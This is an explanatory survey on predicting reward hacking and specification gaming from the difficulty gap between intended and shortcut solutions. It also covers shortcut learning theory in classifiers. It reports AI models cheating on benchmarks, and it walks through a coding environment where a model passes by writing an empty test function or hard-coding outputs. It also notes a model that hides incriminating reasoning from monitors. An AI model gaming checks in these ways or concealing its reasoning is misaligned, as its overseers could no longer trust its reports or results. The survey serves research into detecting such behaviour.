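# Predicting specification gaming from the difficulty gap between intended and shortcut solutions

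## Specification gaming and what it means for a shortcut to be easier

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. It occurs wherever engineers train or test an AI system against a score, because the score is nearly always simpler than what they want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, retell a standard case. Researchers wanted a robotic arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and based its reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting one block onto another is fiddly. The arm instead learned to flip the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward.

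Stacking is the *intended solution* here, the behaviour that earns the reward by doing the task as its designer meant it. Flipping is an *exploit*, a behaviour that earns the reward through a flaw in the specification. Krakovna and colleagues mention only in passing that stacking was more difficult. But if models tend to learn exploits because they are easier than the real task, an engineer who could measure how much easier, before training or early in it, would have some warning of specification gaming. The *difficulty gap* is how much harder the intended solution is to find, learn or carry out than the exploit, for a given model and training set-up.

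People usually call specification gaming *reward hacking* when the objective is a training reward. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true reward*, which would measure what the designer cares about but which usually nobody can write down. Many people also use "reward hacking" to describe a finished model cheating on a test. The test gives the model no reward, so cheating there is evidence of a habit the model acquired earlier, perhaps from training tasks with loopholes.

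In 2026 such cheating is common, though the rate depends heavily on the model and the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 leading models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Under baseline conditions, it found cheating in 37.1% of passes, and only one model did not cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at software repair tasks. The model had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. The evaluation group METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same test harness. METR estimated the length of task that Sol completes half the time at about 11 hours if cheats counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Some newer models appear to cheat far less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat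 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results from the safety firm Gray Swan, whose test of 25 scenarios found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

How far to trust the low numbers is less clear. OpenAI's own test, which tempted GPT-6 Astra to cheat on hard problems, gave a rate of 0.0%, according to the newsletter Transformer. Yet in a simulation over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, 

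In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which is still far from zero. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misconduct could mean that models had learned to evade detection.

### Shortcut learning and hackable proxies

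The idea that models exploit shortcuts because they are easier predates language-model agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) used the term *shortcut learning* for cases where a network learns a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy experiment, a simple network learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so nothing in the pictures indicated that the network should use shape rather than position. The network classified the objects by position and ignored their shape, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved them.

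Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, citing an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. But reward hacking differs from shortcuts in image classification in a way that matters for prediction. An image classifier's shortcut gives the right answers in training and fails later on new data, while an RL exploit fails at the intended task from the start, and a better test could reveal this.

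Geirhos and colleagues explain shortcuts by saying that networks learn the easiest solution available. Taken alone, this is close to circular, because one could call whatever the network learned "the easiest". They recognise this problem and say that what makes a solution easy depends on the network's architecture, its training data, the loss function that scores its errors and the optimiser that adjusts its weights. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken the corner shortcut. Ease therefore depends on both the learner and the task, and a useful prediction needs a measure of ease that can be made before seeing what the network learns.

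Could one instead just check whether a reward is safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what that would take. A *policy* is a rule for behaving, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to possible responses. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

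$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot has three rooms to clean, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises its proxy reward from zero to one and lowers its true reward from two to one.

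Skalse and colleagues then proved that when all policies are allowed, including stochastic ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable. But their definition of hackability concerns what optimisation could do, whatever path training takes, so it cannot be used to predict which runs will go wrong.

### A coding task with two ways to full reward

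*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) built a training environment in which both the intended solution and the shortcut are easy to see. It trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on 992 programming exercises. In one exercise, the model gets three whole numbers and must find the largest number it can make by joining their binary forms in some order. For 1, 2 and 3, the best order is 3, 1, 2, which gives 11110, or 30.

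The prompt states that run_tests() will evaluate the answer but doesn't include the function, so a model can write its own. The reward is half a point for code that compiles, plus three points if the code passes either the hidden tests or the model's own run_tests(). A program that finds the best order earns 3.5 points, but if the model adds a run_tests() that checks nothing, a program that always returns 0 earns the same reward.

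A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at a task. The *solve rate* is the share of rollouts that reach the intended solution, and the *exploit rate* is the share that use the exploit. Deng and colleagues also count a rollout as a hack if it solves the problem but supplies a test function weaker than the hidden tests, so the two categories are not always distinct.

They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model produces a group of rollouts, and training compares each one with the rest of its group. The comparison yields the *advantage*,

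$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two of 16 rollouts on the binary puzzle solve it, one exploits the loophole and 13 compile but give wrong answers, the mean reward is about 1.06. The two honest solutions and the exploit each get an advantage of roughly +2, while the wrong answers each get about −0.5. *RePO* (2025) points out that the advantage is zero when every rollout earns the same reward. A group of eight honest solutions and eight exploits would therefore give GRPO no signal to shift the balance between them.

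The reward in the coding task does not determine whether training produces a policy that always solves the problems or one that always exploits, because both average 3.5. The reward is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, since the policy that always exploits solves nothing yet scores higher than a policy that solves half the problems and compiles the rest, which averages only 2. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It takes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Two very different policies maximise the proxy in the coding task, so whether it counts as hackable under this definition depends on which of them training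 reaches, and something other than the reward must determine that.

Let $d_I$ be the difficulty of the intended solution and $d_E$ the difficulty of the exploit. The hypothesis is that, for a given model, training set-up and task on which the two solutions earn about the same reward, exploitation increases with the gap $d_I - d_E$, whether the gap widens because the exploit got easier or because the task got harder. The rewards must be similar because a higher reward for the exploit could explain the behaviour without any difference in difficulty. In the boat-racing game that Krakovna and colleagues describe, for example, bonus points along the course made circling forever the policy with the highest reward.

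There are competing hypotheses even when the rewards are equal. Perhaps only the difficulty of the exploit, $d_E$, matters, and a model that finds a loophole will use it no matter how well it can do the task. Or perhaps some models are more willing to cheat than others, for reasons unrelated to either difficulty. Greater ability also complicates predictions because it can lower both difficulties at once. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, and Rogero finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

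### Four senses of "easier"

The word "easier" covers at least four things that one could measure, and on the binary puzzle they do not agree.

An exploit may be easier to *extract from the input*. Researchers who study classifiers call the ease of extracting a feature its availability, and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the right label. In the coding task, the exploit is easier to extract because its cue is one sentence that names run_tests(), in nearly the same words under every problem, while the information needed for an honest solution is scattered across the description, the examples and the limits on the input.

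A shortcut may also *need fewer examples to learn* than the intended solution. A test function that checks nothing works unchanged on all 992 exercises, so a few rewarded uses could be enough to teach the exploit. Learning to join binary numbers, however, helps little with an exercise about colouring a grid. The exploit is again easier, probably by a wider margin.

The comparison changes if "easier" means that the untrained model is *more likely to sample the behaviour by chance*. Three numbers have only six orderings, and a reasonably competent model may often write the loop that tries them all. It would seldom write a test function that nobody asked for. If it did so once in a thousand rollouts, the exploit would appear about once every four training steps at Deng and colleagues' default of 256 rollouts per step, while honest solutions to this puzzle might appear in every group. The intended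 solution would then be much easier than the exploit. For a puzzle the model almost never solves, the exploit would be easier, even though it is exactly as rare as before.

Finally, one behaviour may *need less computation once the model knows it*. The difference is small on the puzzle, where the fake test, a program that returns 0 and the loop over six orderings each take a few lines. As problems get harder, a solution needs more computation but the exploit does not. Deng and colleagues capped each answer at 1,536 tokens (word fragments) and switched off the models' separate reasoning stage, which would hinder a long derivation but not the exploit.

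A researcher who measured only the starting solve rate and exploit rate would therefore expect honest answers on the puzzle, while one who counted the examples needed to learn each behaviour would expect fake tests. The disagreement also arises in real experiments. Deng and colleagues ran a companion environment in which the weak check consists of the sample inputs and outputs printed in the prompt. At the start of training, among rollouts that passed only those samples, flawed but genuine attempts were fairly common and plain hard-coding of the expected outputs was much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate as training went on.

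These senses of "easier" probably matter at different stages of training. RL can reinforce only behavior that the model produces, so the probability of sampling an exploit affects whether it is ever reinforced. The number of examples needed to learn the exploit should then affect how quickly it spreads. This mechanism is a conjecture, however, and an experiment that changes "difficulty" usually changes several of these quantities at once.

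### Whether, how soon and on which tasks

The outcome that the gap is meant to predict should be defined as carefully as the difficulty. One possible outcome is whether exploitation ever appears in a training run, which a researcher can test by recording a yes or no for each of many runs or environments and comparing them. The answer depends on how long the runs last, because a rare exploit that has not appeared by step 200 may appear by step 400.

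A gap might instead predict *how soon* exploitation takes over. The usual measure is *onset*, the first training step at which the exploit rate passes a threshold. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at one half:

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\},$$

where $H_t$ is the share of rollouts at step $t$ that they classify as hacks. They found that the starting exploit rate does not settle the onset. Some models that hacked more before training took substantially longer to reach the threshold than models that hacked less, and repeated runs of one identical recipe reached it at different steps. A forecast of onset is for that reason a forecast of a spread of dates, and a measure of difficulty taken once, before training, has to compete with everything that happens during the run.

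The remaining question is which tasks a given model exploits. Answering it requires comparing problems while holding the model fixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gives an example from finished models. In an environment built so that the answers could not leak, nearly every model still tried to recover them, and the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems.

Success in predicting one of these targets does not carry over to the others. In the coding task, the same fake test function works on every problem, so a model might first use it on problems it cannot solve, where the gap is widest, and later use it on problems it had been solving without it. The gap on each problem would then predict where the exploit started, but by the end of the run it would predict almost nothing about where the model used it.

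## Why neural networks favour features that are easy to extract

The effect of how easy a feature is to extract is simpler to isolate in image and toy classifiers than in an RL run, because the data stay fixed and the researcher knows exactly what information the inputs contain. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network could use to predict the label. A *core feature* defines the right answer, as a bird's appearance defines its species, while a *shortcut feature*, such as the water behind the bird, only correlates with the answer in training. Since 2020, several groups have built datasets with both kinds of feature and found that the trained network often uses the shortcut, even when the core feature predicts the label better.

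### Simple features displace better ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature as simpler when its decision boundary needs fewer pieces. Their inputs were lists of numbers, each of which could predict the label on its own. For a *linear* feature, a single threshold separates the two classes. For a *slab* feature, the classes alternate along the number line, so five slabs need four thresholds.

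Researchers trained networks on one linear feature together with as many as 249 five-slab features, all perfectly predictive. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled some of them across the test examples, which breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 249 slab features made no difference. The networks were able to learn the slab features, since those trained on slabs alone reached 100% accuracy with the same number of training examples.

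This tendency is called *simplicity bias*, and it can reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and paired it with seven-slab features that predicted it every time. The networks still used only the linear feature, and got about 95% of test examples right. In an image version of the task, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either a zero to a car or a one to a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. This outcome may not be inevitable, however. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited this task and, by analysing which components of a network matter most, found networks that do use the photographs.

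Counting linear pieces is practical only for toy data. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used a measure that can be applied to real images before the network is trained. They froze an untrained network's random weights, fitted a single linear layer to predict a feature from the network's internal activations, and recorded the accuracy. In pictures of coloured, textured shapes, colour was the easiest to predict, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on data where two of these features predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, matching the order of how easy the features were to predict before training.

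Hermann and Lampinen also tested a less reliable easy feature against a more reliable hard one. The easy feature was linear, and the hard one required computing an exclusive-or, which a single linear layer cannot do. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched only 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that analysing untrained models could predict, with little compute, which features a model will use. Their evidence supports ranking a few features in a few architectures, but it is weaker support for predicting how large the preference will be. For pretrained language models, the corresponding measure is extractability.

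### How an easy feature starves a harder one

Gradient starvation is one explanation for why a network that learns an easy feature doesn't go on to learn the harder one as well. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general account.

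Write the label as $y = \pm 1$ and the network's output as $f$, so that $yf$ is large when the network is confidently right. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$ on each example. Its gradient with respect to the output has size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}.$$

This factor multiplies every weight update from the example, including updates to weights that could detect the harder feature. It equals 0.5 when the network is undecided, but falls to about 0.007, some 75 times smaller, once the easy feature has raised $yf$ to 5. The example then contributes almost nothing to learning, even though the harder feature is still present in the input.

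Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if strengthening $i$ lowers the network's response to $j$ at the end of training. They proved that this happens in networks wide enough to treat as linear in their weights, when two features have unequal strength and the training examples couple them. In a small demonstration, a network learned to separate two classes of points that formed interlocking crescents. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only horizontal position. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and applying several standard forms of regularisation did not make it use vertical position too.

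In one thought experiment, a network is trained on a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. The network could reach zero training loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, learning chess would not reduce the loss further. An experiment on coloured digits showed the same pattern. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale versions of the digits.

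Starvation should be most severe when the easy feature is always right. If it is wrong on 15% of examples, those examples keep a large gradient, and the harder feature could help on them. Even so, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports starvation in images where texture matters, with networks learning from a few coarse patterns and neglecting many finer ones that were more predictive. Without the coarse patterns, the networks could learn from the fine ones.

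### Varying availability and predictivity separately

A feature can dominate learning because it reliably predicts the label or because it is easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the notion of feature strength used by Pezeshki and colleagues combines these two properties. Hermann's team built datasets in which they could adjust each one separately.

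Each example starts as a pair of hidden numbers, a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$. Given the label $y = \pm 1$, the pair comes from a Gaussian distribution with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, variances of 1 and covariance $\sigma_{sc}$, which was 0.6 in the main experiments. The *predictivity* of feature $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label,

$$\rho_i = \Pr\bigl(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\bigr),$$

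and moving the two class means further apart raises it. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to $\mu_i \approx 1.28$, and 0.85 to $\mu_i \approx 1.04$.

The network never receives these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha_i$ is the feature's *amplification*. It resembles a choice of units, since recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes the numbers larger without adding information. Amplification is one form of availability. The other is *nesting*, in which the researchers pass a feature through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network before it enters $x$. The information survives, but recovering it means undoing every layer.

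Even an optimal classifier may make some use of the shortcut, because both features are correlated with the label and with each other, so Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the optimal classifier for the same data. When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, one can calculate that the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Its accuracy is roughly 90.7%, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, so the shortcut adds very little to a classifier that already uses the core feature.

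They then probed each classifier at 900 points on a grid covering all combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. Its *reliance* on the shortcut is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\Bigl|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Bigr| - \Bigl|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Bigr|\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's decision, coded as 0 or 1. A classifier that uses only the shortcut gets +1, and one that uses only the core feature gets −1. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

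The standard network had eight layers of 128 units and trained on 3,200 examples, and the results are averages over ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured whichever was more available. They favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, if it was sufficiently more available. One setting that produced a bias had an availability ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85. The paper plots the decisions of one trained model with a bias of 0.53. A network with a bias of that size may still use the core feature. When the predictivities are 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, the optimal classifier's reliance works out at about −0.67, so a network with a bias of 0.53 would use the two features about equally when it should use mostly the core one.

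Hermann and colleagues held the ratio at 64 and the predictivity at 0.85, and found that deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. This was true of both ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, and tanh units, which squash values into a fixed range. As expected, when both features had the same amplification, networks favoured a shortcut that was not nested over a core feature nested under several layers.

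Engineers can remove the kind of amplification used in these experiments by rescaling inputs before training, but a feature's size in an image plays a similar role and is harder to standardise. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle whose colour carried the shortcut value and a square whose colour carried the core value, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify the pictures. When the features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle got larger. With a circle four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when it was the less predictive feature.

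They found a similar effect in photographs of waterbirds and land birds. The network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking or removing parts of the background, or taking away its colour, made the network rely more on the bird. These manipulations also removed some information, so they isolate availability less cleanly than the synthetic data do.

### The kernel account

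Theorists have explained part of this with the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which describes how training on one input changes a network's output on another. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ and weights $\omega$, it is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\omega f(x)\cdot\nabla_\omega f(x').$$

If the neural tangent kernel (NTK) has a large value at $x$ and $x'$, a gradient step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ a lot. The kernel barely changes while a very wide network trains, so one can solve for the whole course of training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) sets out the steps.

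Let $r$ be the list of errors on the training examples, each one the label minus the output. With squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the errors change according to

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta K r.$$

Correcting one example also moves the outputs on others, so in general the errors mix. But some patterns of error keep their shape. These are the *eigenvectors* $v_i$ of the kernel, which satisfy $K v_i = \lambda_i v_i$, and the number $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's *eigenvalue*. After time $t$, the fraction of the error remaining along $v_i$ is $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$. If one pattern has 100 times the eigenvalue of another, then by the time training has removed 99% of the error along the first, it has removed only about 4.5% along the second. An *eigenfunction* is the same idea for a whole distribution of inputs $p$ instead of a finite training set. It is a function $\phi$ for which

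$$\int K(x,z)\,\phi(z)\,p(z)\,dz = \lambda\,\phi(x).$$

Amplifying a feature raises the eigenvalues of the patterns that depend on it. The kernel of a linear network is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, so an availability ratio of 64 multiplies the shortcut's contribution to the kernel by $64^2 = 4{,}096$ relative to the core feature's. A linear network should therefore also learn the shortcut first. With enough training, however, the slower feature catches up and the network ends up nearly unbiased, because squared error has one best linear solution regardless of how the features are scaled. Learning speed alone therefore does not explain the bias that remains in nonlinear networks.

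To explain the bias towards easily extracted features, Hermann and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the points in each class lie close together, and replaced the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Under these assumptions, the linear kernel has a single eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, which is a weighted sum of the two features. The ReLU kernel has a second, which depends on the input's length and on the square of the cosine of its angle to the class average. A strongly amplified feature dominates both the length and the angle, which gives a rough intuition for why the network favours it.

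They then calculated how the network's predictions change when one rescales each feature slightly. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, at every order of derivative. In a ReLU network, the sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and differ at the ninth. Writing $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the features' amplifications, the difference has the same sign as

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

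The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and $\mu$, where $\mu$ rises with predictivity. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the network favours the shortcut once it is about 1.24 times as available as the core feature. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.6 would need to be about five times as available. These ratios predict which feature the network favours, but not how strongly, so a network just past the threshold might show no noticeable bias.

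Lim and colleagues object that points in real datasets are often widely scattered, and they study a different source of ease, the frequency of the shortcut. In their model, most training examples fall in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label, and a few fall in clusters where it does not. They proved that, for a linear network, directions towards the heavier clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut faster. The shortcut also keeps more influence after training. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

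$$\frac{\pi_k m_k}{V + \pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from the origin and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data, with $m_k = 1$ for both. If $V$ is 0.5, the weights are about 0.66 and 0.09. If $V$ is 0.001, they are both close to 1, and the imbalance hardly matters.

This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased. The weights in this formula are those of the best linear fit to the training data, and Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance that the data justify when they measure bias. A linear network can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut and still have almost no shortcut bias in their sense. The total reliance may matter more to an engineer worried about what happens if the correlation no longer holds.

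The result also limits how much gradient starvation can explain. Lim and colleagues found shortcut learning with squared error as well as cross-entropy, and also when they penalised large outputs, a remedy Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed. Hermann and colleagues had trained with squared error too. Shortcut learning therefore has causes other than the way cross-entropy flattens out on confident answers.

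### Measuring availability on real data

The kernel also suggests a measure of availability for real datasets. Lim and colleagues take a candidate rule, such as "water in the background means waterbird", and write $g$ for the list of labels it would give the training examples. Its availability is

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ measures the overall size of the kernel. The score is high when $g$ lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which means that the network in its current state would learn the rule quickly.

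In digit images with a small patch as the shortcut, availability rose as the researchers enlarged the patch from one pixel wide to seven. In photographs of birds and of celebrities, the shortcut rule was slightly more available than the true label. After 1,000 training updates with cross-entropy, the difference on the bird data averaged 0.015 over five runs, with a spread of 0.045. The difference was clearer on coloured digits, at 0.098 with a spread of 0.013. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut rules for the photographs by looking at what trained networks predicted on the test set, so a forecaster working before training would have to guess the candidate rules.

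Lim and colleagues also report a case in which the measure fails. They shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The background-only rule had a lower availability than the true label throughout, yet the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background rule. This happened because the network first learned another shortcut, which was to answer "land bird" every time, since most of the birds were land birds. The true label agreed with that constant answer more often than the background rule did. They conclude that availability cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns after another one. This limitation matters for RL environments, which may contain several loopholes.

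Availability also depends on what the network has already learned. In a dataset of dogs and cats where colour was the shortcut, a ResNet-18 that started untrained relied on colour. A version pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection that includes dogs and cats, relied more on the animals themselves. For that network, the true label was more available than colour.

Architecture also affects how easily a network learns a feature. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a simple feature, and uses a family of puzzles whose difficulty is easy to adjust. The network must discover which half of a string of bits matters and report whether the number of ones in that half is odd or even. A longer string makes the feature harder to extract. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, handled noisy labels better than plain multilayer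 networks but did worse on long strings, even with plenty of data. The comparison is confounded because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different training settings.

The balance can also shift with the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. A more complex rule costs $\Delta L$ extra bits to describe but saves $\Delta D$ bits per example by predicting better. It gives the shorter total description once the number of examples exceeds

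$$N^* = \frac{\Delta L}{\Delta D}.$$

A rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example becomes worthwhile after 10,000 examples. On images with adjustable features, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the order this theory predicts. If the shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the core feature does, $\Delta D$ is zero and no amount of data will make the network switch. For a similar reason, training on more coding exercises with the same loophole might not discourage an exploit, because the exploit earns full reward on all of them.

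### Choosing a feature and choosing a behaviour

Findings about classifiers may not carry over directly to agents, because agents have to find exploits by trial and error. Every image a classifier trains on contains both the easy feature and the hard one, along with the right label, so the network can learn about either from any example. RL can reinforce an exploit only after the model has sampled it, so a loophole that looks highly available in the prompt could go unused for a whole run, while an obscure one could become common because the model happened to try it early.

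Something similar to starvation occurs in RL. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the others. But an agent's training data also change as it learns, so a behaviour it stops sampling disappears from the data. By contrast, a feature that a classifier neglects stays in every image, where a different loss could still make the network learn it.

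Predictivity has no exact counterpart either. The closest is how reliably a behaviour earns reward, and an exploit may earn it more reliably than the intended solution. In the coding task of Deng and colleagues, a fake test that always passes earns the reward every time, while an honest attempt earns it only when the program is correct. By contrast, Hermann and colleagues made their shortcut no more reliable than the core feature, so any preference for it had to come from its availability.

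## Measuring which feature a pretrained model will use

*Extractability* is availability measured in a pretrained model, before anyone trains it further on a particular task. Researchers measure it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from the model's internal activations.

A probe's accuracy can be a misleading score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, an early pretrained language model, for parts of speech and for meaningless labels assigned to each word at random. At the model's lowest layer, the probe got 93.7% of the real labels right and 96.3% of the random ones. It had enough capacity to memorise the random labels, and its accuracy did not measure how much data that took.

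### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov's remedy was to score a probe by how well it compresses the labels. Suppose Alice has a list of texts with their labels, and Bob has only the texts. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and they agree in advance on a pretrained model, a probe and a way of training it. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels uncompressed, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both of them then train the probe on those labels. Its predictions make the next portion cheaper to send, because a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total is the *online code length*,

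$$L = t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{j=t_1+1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $q_j$ is the probability that the probe, trained on all the earlier portions, gives to the correct label of example $j$. This is an estimate of the *minimum description length* (MDL) of the labels, and a short code means high extractability.

The following invented example has 800 texts and two features, each present in half of the texts. The table gives the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, treated as constant within each portion.

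| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Easy feature | Bits | Hard feature | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.90 | 15 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.98 | 6 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.99 | 6 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | | | 127 | | 319 |

By the end the probe detects both features well, but the hard one needs a code two and a half times as long because the probe took longer to learn it. In the ELMo experiment, the code for the parts of speech took about 173,000 bits and the code for the random labels took 302,000, although the probe was more accurate on the random labels. A code can be longer than the uncompressed labels. If a probe has overfitted a small first portion of the data and gives a correct label a probability of 0.01, encoding that label takes 6.6 bits instead of one.

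### Predicting feature use after fine-tuning

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used code lengths to study why BERT, a language model from Google, relied on a shortcut when a better feature was available. Earlier researchers had *fine-tuned* BERT (trained it further on one task) to predict whether one sentence implies another. The fine-tuned model classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were true implications. But probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the model could have used that information instead of word overlap.

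Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is how extractable each feature is before fine-tuning, and the other is how much evidence the training data contain against the shortcut. They call the core feature the *target*, $t$, and the shortcut feature *spurious*, $s$. In most of their training examples both features are present or both are absent. The rest are counterexamples, in which the shortcut appears without the target and the label follows the target. The measure of relative extractability is

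$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)},$$

which is above 1 when the target is easier to extract than the shortcut. In the invented example above, with the easy feature as the shortcut, it would be about 0.4.

A toy version used sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the shortcut. When the target was the presence of a 1, which was about as easy to extract as the shortcut, a small network learned to use the target once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which was much harder to extract (the ratio was 0.001), the network kept making mistakes even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

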